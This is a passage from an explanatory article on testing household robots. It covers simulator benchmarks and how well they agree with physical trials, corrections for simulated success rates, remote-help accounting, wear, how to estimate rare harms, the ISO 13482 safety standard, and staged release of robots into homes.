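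Small errors in the simulated success rate for each step also grow over the full routine, which is what the owner cares about. If attempts are independent, a robot that puts away each toy 97% of the time in simulation clears all 14 toys in 65% of simulated trials. If its real rate is 94% per toy, it clears them all in only 42% of real trials.

Reports on simulators usually measure agreement with two kinds of correlation. Spearman correlation compares how simulation and physical tests rank the policies, and equals 1 if the rankings are the same. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. In the example with the three policies, both would equal 1 despite the 30-point error.

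### RoboLab, MolmoSpaces and RoboDojo

RoboLab uses its simulator only for testing. Yang and colleagues tested policies that had learned to control a robot arm from recordings of real robots, so they couldn't score well by learning the simulator's quirks. The 120 tasks involve picking up and placing objects on a table. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of trials, and in 15.3% when the instructions were vague.

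For four of the policies, the team compared simulated success rates with ratings from RoboArena, which tests policies on real robots. The policies ranked in the same order on both (a Spearman correlation of 1.00), and the Pearson correlation was 0.68. A random ranking of four policies would match perfectly one time in 24, compared with one in six for three policies. But RoboArena's ratings are Elo scores, which measure how policies perform relative to one another, so this agreement can't show that a policy with a 28% success rate in simulation would succeed at the same rate on a real table.

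*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) offers far more variety, with over 230,000 indoor scenes and 130,000 objects. It tests policies in unseen scenes without retraining them on the benchmark. For picking up objects, simulated results correlated strongly with physical results from 752 RoboArena tasks (Pearson 0.96, Spearman 0.98). The large number of tasks makes the physical scores more precise, but each policy still contributes only one point to the correlation. Results for opening and closing things also agreed, though with more uncertainty because there were fewer physical trials.

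A pick in MolmoSpaces succeeds if the robot lifts the named object by at least one centimetre. Carrying a toy rabbit across a room and putting it in a basket involves much more, so the high correlation doesn't apply to the toy routine.

The wording of the instruction also affected the comparison between policies. With phrases common in the training data, π0 came within 1% of π0.5, but with other wording the gap was 14%. A tester who used only one phrase could conclude that the policies were almost equal or that one was clearly better, depending on the phrase.

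*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides training data for 34 of its 42 simulated tasks and keeps the other eight for testing. The skills those eight require appear in the training data, but in other contexts. In another 12 tasks, half the trials have changed backgrounds, lighting, objects and clutter, with up to 25 distracting objects on the table. Hidden layouts also help check whether developers have tuned a policy to the public ones.

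RoboDojo also has 18 physical tasks, with ten trials per policy on each. An overlay on the camera image helps testers put objects back in the same places, and three people score every recording blind. However, the physical tasks are deliberately different from the simulated ones, so if a policy scores 60% in simulation and 40% in the physical tests, the drop may be due to harder real-world conditions or to harder tasks.

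| Benchmark | What it holds out | Agreement with physical results |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab | The whole simulator | Same order for four policies, but no check of success rates |
| MolmoSpaces | Scenes, with no retraining on the benchmark | Strong for picking up objects, less certain for opening and closing |
| RoboDojo | Eight tasks, some objects and scenes, and hidden layouts | No direct comparison, because the physical tasks differ |

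RoboLab and MolmoSpaces compare simulated and physical results on short tasks for a robot arm. Neither tests whether a simulator can predict how often a mobile robot completes a household routine.

Simulation can still suggest which weaknesses to look for. Covering the wrist camera in MolmoSpaces reduced π0.5's success rate to 2%, while covering the other camera reduced it to 20%. In two simple RoboLab tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 60% of trials when the wrist camera had moved and 85% when the external camera had moved. Problems with the wrist camera reduced success more in both simulators, so a developer has good reason to test a loose or dirty wrist camera first on the real robot.

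Generated homes need checking too. In the most varied set of MolmoSpaces scenes, about a third failed a test of whether doors, drawers and similar parts could move far enough, mostly because of the layout. If a simulated chair blocks the fridge, the robot's failure to open it isn't evidence of poor skill.

### Correcting a simulated success rate

A tester can correct a simulated success rate by running some set-ups both ways. Each pair consists of a physical trial and a simulated trial with the same room, toys, starting position and interruption. The corrected rate is

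corrected rate = P + w × (S_all − S_pairs)

where P is the success rate in the physical trials, S_pairs is the rate in their simulated partners, and S_all is the rate in a much larger set of simulated trials. The weight w sets how strongly the simulation affects the result.

Suppose the toy robot succeeds in 74% of 5,000 simulated trials. The tester also runs 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
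|---|---|---|
| Physical success | 58 | 2 |
| Physical failure | 12 | 28 |

The robot succeeded in 60 of the physical trials and 70 of the simulated ones. With w = 1, the corrected rate is

60% + (74% − 70%) = 64%

The simulator overestimated the success rate by 10 percentage points in the paired tests, so its overall rate of 74% is probably too high. But the paired tests also seem to have been slightly harder than usual, because the simulated robot succeeded in 70% of them and 74% overall. The correction therefore raises the physical success rate by 4 points, from 60% to 64%.

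If the trials are independent, adding simulation to the 100 physical trials reduces the margin of error from nearly 10 points either way to about 7. Matching that precision without simulation would take about 180 physical trials.

This works because the physical and simulated results usually agreed within a pair. If the robot had still succeeded in 60 physical and 70 simulated trials, but the results within each pair had been unrelated, the margin with w = 1 would have grown to about 13 points because the simulation would only have added noise. The best weight would then have been zero, which leaves the physical result of 60% and its original margin, so the 5,000 simulated trials would not have replaced any physical ones.

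More generally, let r be the correlation between the physical and simulated outcomes within pairs. With the best weight and a very large number of simulated trials, n physical trials are worth about

n / (1 − r²)

trials without simulation.

| Correlation r | What 100 paired physical trials are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The correlations for RoboLab and MolmoSpaces can't go into this formula because they compare average scores across policies, while r measures whether one policy succeeds and fails in the same set-ups in simulation as in reality. A simulator could rank every policy correctly and still have an r near zero if the simulated robot fails in set-ups where it drops the rabbit, while the real one fails in different set-ups, where it gets stuck behind the sofa. The average scores from RobotAgentBench can't be used to calculate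 r either. If the real robot's results vary between runs of the same set-up, even a perfect simulator can't reach an r of 1.

The pairs also have to be a random sample of the conditions the larger simulation covers. A hundred pairs in one living room can correct the estimate for that room, but the simulator's error may be different in other rooms.

Each paired home also needs a simulated copy. In the example, the correction saves about 80 physical trials, or 20 hours. If the 100 pairs come from 25 homes, copying a home has to take less than 48 minutes on average. Otherwise, running more physical trials would be faster.

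## What can a good test result not show about reliability in real homes?

Suppose the developer of the toy-collecting robot has tested it well. The homes and toys were new, and the robot filled the basket in 75% of many trials, so the margin of error is small. A customer who expects 75% at home still relies on five assumptions:

1. The test homes resemble customers' homes.
2. The tested tasks resemble what people will ask for.
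3. The interruptions in the test resemble those of daily life.
4. The robot and its software stay the same.
5. The tester counted all the help the robot received.

Running more trials of the same kind makes the 75% more precise but doesn't make any of these assumptions more likely to be true.

### From the test homes to a customer's home

GigaAI, a Chinese developer, makes the SeeLight S1, a home robot with two arms on a wheeled base. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a demonstration in a model apartment of about 150 square metres in Wuhan. One robot heated chicken and loaded a dishwasher while another folded clothes. The robots had trained on site for less than a month, so this wasn't a zero-shot test. GigaAI wants its next model to have a smaller chassis for compact kitchens and bathrooms, which suggests a small flat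 would be harder for the S1 than the model apartment was.

A developer who knows how customers' homes differ from the test homes can correct for part of the difference. Suppose the robot succeeds in 70% of trials in homes without small children and 45% in homes with them. If 80% of the trials took place in homes without small children, the average is

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 45 = 65%

A routine might succeed in 70% of runs in homes without small children and 45% in homes with them. If 60% of customers have small children, the average success rate across all customers will be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45% = 55%. Reweighting the test results this way works only for kinds of home that were in the test. If none of the test homes had stairs, the results give no estimate for homes that do.

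Better evidence would come from a random sample of customers' homes, with separate results for each kind of household. GigaAI has announced a free trial with 100 robots, and its co-founder Zhu Zheng says the company will choose participants to cover diverse family structures, according to People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026). People eager to take part had already sent more than 2,000 messages. Volunteers aren't typical residents, but this is a smaller problem than it might seem because buyers aren't typical either. A larger worry is that people may forgive mistakes by a free robot that they wouldn't accept from one they had paid for.

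The volunteers' messages also included requests that went far beyond the tested tasks. One couple, both 75, wanted a robot to do the chores, remind them to take their medication and chat with them. The Conversation points out that no robot can yet reliably do all the laundry, from carrying the basket to the machine to ironing the clothes. If an owner reads a success rate for folding towels and then tells the robot to "do the laundry", the request includes tasks that the test didn't cover.

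To check this assumption, a developer needs a log of every customer request, including those the robot declines. If 30% of requests are for routines the robot can do, and it succeeds in 75% of those, it fulfils 22.5% of all requests.

GigaAI's vice-president Ye Yun told the newspaper that the S1 adapts when furniture moves and keeps working until it has finished, even when someone deliberately disrupts it. He gave no success rates, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked his claims. Someone staging a disruption usually moves an object and steps back, but a child may do it ten more times because the robot's reaction is funny. Continuing to work can also be the wrong response, such as when the child's hand is in the basket.

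Records from homes would show how often each kind of interruption happens. In the earlier test plan, the robot filled the basket in 75% of undisturbed trials and 55% of trials in which someone took a toy back out. If a family's toddler does this every other evening, the robot would fill the basket about 65% of the time.

Home robots are often designed to keep changing after they are tested. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced in *NEO Home Robot* that NEO, 1X's home robot, would gain abilities with every software update. Ye says the S1 keeps learning through daily use. If each robot learned separately from its own home, every home would soon have a different version, and no single test result would apply to all of them.

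An update can also make some robots worse while the average improves. For example, a new version might fix a regular failure in eight homes out of 100 but make the robots in five others regularly fail at something they used to do. A developer can catch some of these cases by repeating a fixed set of trials before every update and sending the update to a few homes first, and can keep the old version available. Developers should also report the software version with every result.

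### How remote help hides failures

1X sells human help as part of the product. The order page for 1X's *NEO* gives "Get the door" as an example of what the robot does by itself and "Laundry" as an example of a job that an expert supervises remotely. According to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, the owner schedules a session and gives the expert access by voice or phone. The expert sees the home through the robot's cameras and controls the robot with a virtual-reality headset. Light rings on the robot's head change colour while the expert is connected, so people in the room can tell that a person is in control.

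Suppose the toy robot works for 100 evenings. It fills the basket alone on 56 of them, an expert finishes the job on 38, and the toys stay on the floor on 6. The owner comes home to a tidy room on 94 evenings, and 94% may be the right measure for someone who wants a tidy room. But we need the robot's 56% success rate without help to judge the policy, or to predict what will happen if the company raises the price of help or has too few experts on a busy evening.

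Scheduled help can hide failures even when the developer publishes a separate success rate for work without help. Suppose a home has 60 easy chores and 40 hard ones, and the robot succeeds with 90% of the easy chores and 20% of the hard ones. If it attempts all 100 alone, it completes

0.9 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 62

If the owner books an expert for every hard chore, the robot attempts only the 60 easy ones and completes 54. Its success rate without help is now 90%, although the policy hasn't improved. The report therefore has to include the chores the robot never tried alone.

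Residents also help the robot without anyone recording it. They may pick up the small blocks before it starts, or push the armchair out of its way. A short daily question in an app ("Did you do anything to help?") would reveal some of this help, and video could reveal more if the family agrees.

The record for each routine should include who helped, for how many minutes and at which milestone. Testers can then calculate how long the robot works before someone has to step in. If experts spent ten minutes on each of the 38 evenings, the robot needed 380 minutes of human work to tidy 94 rooms, or about four minutes per room. Market Business News argues that buyers should count this work when they judge both a robot's economics and its autonomy.

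1X may have little commercial reason to report its robot's autonomous and remotely operated work separately. The Robot Report suggests that remotely operated cleaning could bring the company subscription income long before the robot can work alone. If so, good sales would be weak evidence that the robot can clean without an operator.

Remote control can still be useful in testing. In a press test of a predecessor of the NEO now on sale, a person controlled the robot throughout. Notebookcheck reports that the robot took 67 seconds to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, and that the door was the main difficulty. According to SMARTmania, it also nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The test did not test the policy, but it suggests that some of the difficulty came from the robot's body or the remote controls, so a better policy might not have removed it.

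### From one trial to a year of evenings

A robot with a high success rate per trial can still fail often enough to bother its owner. If an owner asks for one routine a day and the robot succeeds with probability p each time, the expected number of failures in a year is 365 × (1 − p), and the chance of a week without failure is p⁷.

| Success per routine | Expected failures in a year | Chance of a week without failure |
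|---|---|---|
| 56% | 161 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 37 | 48% |
| 95% | 18 | 70% |
| 99% | 3.7 | 93% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 99.3% |

The 56% in the first row is Figure's average success rate for three routines in 30 homes. A robot with that rate, run once each evening, would fail about three times a week. At 99%, it would fail about once every three months, which many owners might accept for tidying toys but not for switching off the stove.

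The last column assumes that days are independent and that every home has the same success rate. The yearly average doesn't depend on either assumption, as long as the average rate stays the same. Suppose instead that the robot succeeds 90% of the time in half of the homes and 22% in the other half. The average is still 56%, but about 24% of homes have no failures in a given week. Nearly all of these are in the better half. In the other half, the robot fails on more than five evenings a week, so those owners will probably return it.

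#### What changes over months

Trials spread over a few weeks can't show how a robot ages. The rubber on its fingers wears smooth, its joints loosen, and its camera lens collects greasy fingerprints. The strongest level of blur in the blurred-image test stopped GR00T completely, so a dirty lens may matter more than a worn motor. If a robot does a task once a day and its success rate falls steadily from 99% to 97% over a year, the owner sees about 7.3 failures instead of 3.7. To find out whether wear or something in the home caused the fall, the developer would have to repeat the original test with the used robots.

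Factories offer some evidence on wear. BMW reports that the Figure 02 robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours at its plant in South Carolina, according to Market Business News. Collecting toys for 14 minutes every evening takes about 85 hours a year, so 1,250 hours equals almost 15 years of tidying. However, the factory doesn't have the carpets, dog hair or toddlers found in many homes, and operating hours don't show how often engineers replaced parts.

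Residents also adapt, by leaving the basket where the robot finds it most easily and no longer asking for jobs that it usually gets wrong. Both habits raise the measured success rate. The first can be reasonable, since people also clear the floor for a robot vacuum cleaner, but part of the improvement comes from the residents' work.

Families who drop out of a trial can distort the result even more. Suppose 100 families start a trial and use their robots equally often. The robots succeed 30% of the time in 20 of the homes and 80% of the time in the rest, for an average of 70%. If those 20 families leave after a month, the average rises to 80% even though the robots have not changed. A report on a long trial should keep the families who left in its main table and give their reasons for leaving.

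### How often a robot fails and how badly

A success rate counts leaving a toy on the rug and knocking a lamp onto a child as one failure each. A robot that misses a toy every third evening but never hurts anyone may be a better choice than one that tidies perfectly but pulls over a lamp once a year. Testers therefore need to define harm beforehand and count harmful events separately, in both successful and failed trials. The definition could include injuries, damage above a certain cost, and dangerous actions that happened to have no consequences, such as switching off the wrong appliance in HomeLoop.

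Suppose none of 420 independent trials causes harm. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as

3/420 ≈ 0.7% per routine

which is 2.6 harmful events a year in a home that runs one routine a day. If the danger is concentrated in a few kinds of home, the uncertainty is larger.

Larger trials help, but the number of robots in use may grow faster than the evidence. A hundred robots that each run one routine a day for a year complete 36,500 routines. If none causes harm, the upper limit falls to about one event in 12,000 routines. 1X (2026) gives the capacity of its new California factory as 10,000 robots a year. If 10,000 robots each ran one routine a day, a rate at that limit would mean about 300 harmful events a year, which the trial could not rule out.

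Trials alone are therefore a slow and expensive way to find rare harm, and people would be injured in the process. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such harm earlier, so that they can act before it happens in a trial. They list what could hurt someone, work out which events would lead to it, and judge how severe and how likely the harm is and whether the person could avoid it. For the toy robot, one entry might be a toddler's hand in the basket as the gripper comes down. The injury could be a crushed finger, the situation is likely in a family home, and a toddler can't be relied on to pull away.

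#### Limits that don't depend on the policy

The most dependable remedy is to make the harmful movement physically impossible. If the gripper's motor is too weak to crush a finger, no movement the policy computes can crush one, even in situations that no tester imagined. 1X makes this kind of argument for NEO, which weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body and motors that pull on tendons. In its launch announcement, 1X calls NEO the safest humanoid on earth but gives no injury data or comparison with other robots.

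Speed limits work in a similar way. A robot that moves at speed v, needs time t to react and slows down at rate a travels

v × t + v²/(2a)

before it stops. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, it needs about 28 centimetres at half a metre per second, and 80 centimetres at one metre per second. Doubling the speed nearly triples the distance.

Stopping is also harder for some robots than for others. A robot on a wide wheeled base can usually cut power to its wheels and stay upright, but a two-legged robot may fall over if it cuts power to its legs. If a 30-kilogram robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 235 joules, more than 60 times the robot's kinetic energy when walking at half a metre per second. A legged robot therefore needs a safe way to stand, kneel or sit before it shuts down, and the developer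 has to test this with an arm outstretched and a load in the hand.

GigaAI's developers say the S1 stops instantly when it detects children or animals nearby, according to Antena 3's *Roboții umanoizi care fac ouă ochiuri, spală rufe și fac curat*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. But any moving robot travels some distance before it stops, and the mechanism doesn't help if the child is out of the sensors' view. It could also stop the robot too often. One person who wrote to GigaAI has two dogs and two cats, so a robot in her home might be stopped for most of the day.

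Limits on force and speed can't prevent every kind of harm. A gentle, slow robot can still put a tea towel on a hot stove or bring someone the wrong pills. Reducing those risks requires limits on what the robot may do and tests of its decisions.

### What the safety standard covers

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for home robots. Its 2014 edition was the first to specify safety requirements for personal care robots, according to the British standards body BSI. The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will replace it and covers robots in personal and commercial use, except industrial and medical robots. In June 2026 the second edition was still a final draft awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition remained the published one.

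The draft that ISO circulated for comments in 2024 gives a good idea of what the revision covers. It deals with hazards such as batteries, power failure, collisions, tipping over with a load, poor durability and the robot's autonomous decisions. For most of them, it goes through the same sequence:

- design that avoids the hazard
- safeguards against what remains
- information for the user
- verification that the measures work

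For the toddler's hand, this could mean a weak, padded gripper, a stop when the gripper meets unexpected resistance, a warning in the manual, and a test with a dummy hand.

Another chapter covers the control system, including stopping, braking, speed, force, stability and the sensing of objects and floors. It bases the required performance of a safety function on how severe and how probable the harm would be, and whether people could avoid it. There are also separate entries for autonomous, semi-autonomous and manual operation, which matters for robots that get remote help.

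The draft has no chapter on how often a robot must complete its chores, how many unfamiliar homes the maker must test it in, or how to choose which objects to keep unseen until the test, so the maker decides these things. This is reasonable for a safety standard, because a robot that seldom finishes a job can still be safe. But buyers shouldn't take "complies with ISO 13482" as evidence that the robot will complete its chores.

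A certificate for factory use would be even less relevant. The current industrial standard, ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), excludes settings open to the public or people of all ages, such as consumer products. BMW also reports that its pilot used extra safety barriers and partitions, which a living room would not have.

### Releasing a robot in stages

Staged release limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. A developer starts with few homes and simple tasks, and adds more only when the results meet conditions set in advance. For the toy robot, the plan might look like this:

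| Stage | Homes and tasks | Help | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory and empty rented homes, soft toys and blocks | Tester in the room | No known fault that could injure someone; success rate above the agreed minimum |
| 2 | 100 homes of informed employees, same tasks | Supervisor with a stop button | 3,000 routines without a harmful event |
| 3 | 100 volunteer families, same tasks | Remote help, with every minute recorded | Success without help stays above the minimum for six months; no harmful event |
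| 4 | More homes, new tasks one at a time | Remote help on request | Separate review for each new task |

The number of homes added at each step of a rollout should depend on the evidence so far. After 3,000 routines without harm, the upper limit on the rate of harmful events is one in 1,000 routines. A month in 100 family homes would add another 3,000 routines, which could include about three harmful events if the true rate is at that limit. At the same rate, going straight to 10,000 homes could mean about ten a day.

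1X's 2026 rollout of NEO includes parts of such a plan. The company said in April that robots from its factory were going to its research laboratory and internal home testing before the first customers. 1X's *Neo Cooking with Nick* explains that cooking won't be available to the first users because the company wants NEO to gain experience with safer tasks before it handles sharp or hot objects. Owners can also mark rooms that the robot must not enter, though it then can't clean them.

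GigaAI's schedule is less clear. Antena 3 reported in May that 100 robots would go into housing for employees of high-tech companies that month, and that families in Wuhan would receive robots in 2027. On 7 June, Shen and Du wrote that the first 100 had entered household testing and that trials would open to real households in the third quarter. A day later, People's Daily Online reported that the company planned to send 100 robots to ordinary households in that quarter. The reports may describe different stages of one programme. GigaAI's promotional video shows the S1 cooking tomatoes and eggs, whereas 1X is withholding that function.

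Neither company appears to have published success rates, hours of remote help or counts of harmful events from homes. In the autumn of 2026, NEO was still on pre-order. GigaAI says it will give users a channel for feedback and, with their consent, collect data to identify faults. That is a useful start, but feedback alone undercounts failures because people don't report every minor one, such as a toy left under the sofa. Automatic records can count the total number of routines, while residents can report damage and near misses that the robot's sensors didn't detect.

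The plan also needs stopping criteria, written before the first home visit. One rule could halt every robot with the same software after any injury, fire or fall onto a person, until engineers have found the cause. Another could stop the team from adding new homes if robots make unexpected contact with people more than twice per 1,000 routines. Someone who isn't responsible for sales or the release date should have the authority to apply these rules. Otherwise, a team under pressure may treat each incident as an exception.

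### Should robots go into homes before they are reliable?

People who favour early home use argue that no laboratory can supply enough variety. Zhu calls real households messy, unpredictable and constantly changing, and says trials there will let GigaAI test and refine its robot. Bernt Børnich, who founded 1X, describes a social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 provide data from their homes that the company needs to improve the robot. SMARTmania reports that sharing is optional and that 1X promises the robot will work without it.

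The argument for testing with people who live with the robot is weaker for objects and layouts than for daily life. Physical Intelligence sent its own robots to about 100 locations, and Figure trained on recordings that people made of themselves. Both reported better results in unfamiliar homes without first selling a robot to the residents. Rented homes can also provide new sofas, beds and floor plans. But a developer needs people who live with the robot to learn how it handles a year of wear, a child who has grown bored with it, or an owner who has stopped picking up the small blocks.

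Opponents of early release argue that residents shouldn't bear the burden of finding basic faults. Shen and Du cite media reports about people who tried robot housekeeping services. Tidying four books could take more than five minutes, folding one garment often took over ten, and a robot sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug. The developers could have discovered the spilling by testing their robots with a mug of water on a laboratory table.

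The chance of seeing a fault in testing depends heavily on how often it occurs. If it appears in a share f of routines, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Fault appears in | 44 trials | 240 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 routine in 10 | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 routine in 100 | 36% | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 1 routine in 1,000 | 4% | 21% | 95% |

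At 15 minutes per trial, a developer can find a fault that occurs in one in ten trials in about 11 hours, so there is no good excuse for leaving customers to discover it. Finding a fault that occurs in one in 1,000 trials with the same confidence would take about 1,150 hours, and some rare faults never appear in a laboratory. There is a strong argument for looking for such faults in homes, provided that they are unlikely to hurt anyone.

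Consent resolves only part of the objection. An adult can accept the risk of a broken mug, but a visiting grandchild has not agreed to any risk. The people who most need a robot may also be the ones it could hurt most. The couple who wrote to GigaAI live without help and struggle with cooking and cleaning, so waiting for a robot does them real harm, but a fall caused by one could do them far more.

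Who pays for a home trial also matters. GigaAI offers its trial free. Early buyers of NEO pay $20,000 for a robot that its maker, 1X, describes as having "basic autonomy", and those who share data also help to train it. A company can collect the same experience while taking on more of the cost, for example by paying the families, insuring them against damage and sending a supervisor for the first weeks. If the company finds this too expensive for 100 homes, the expense is some indication of the faults it still expects to find.
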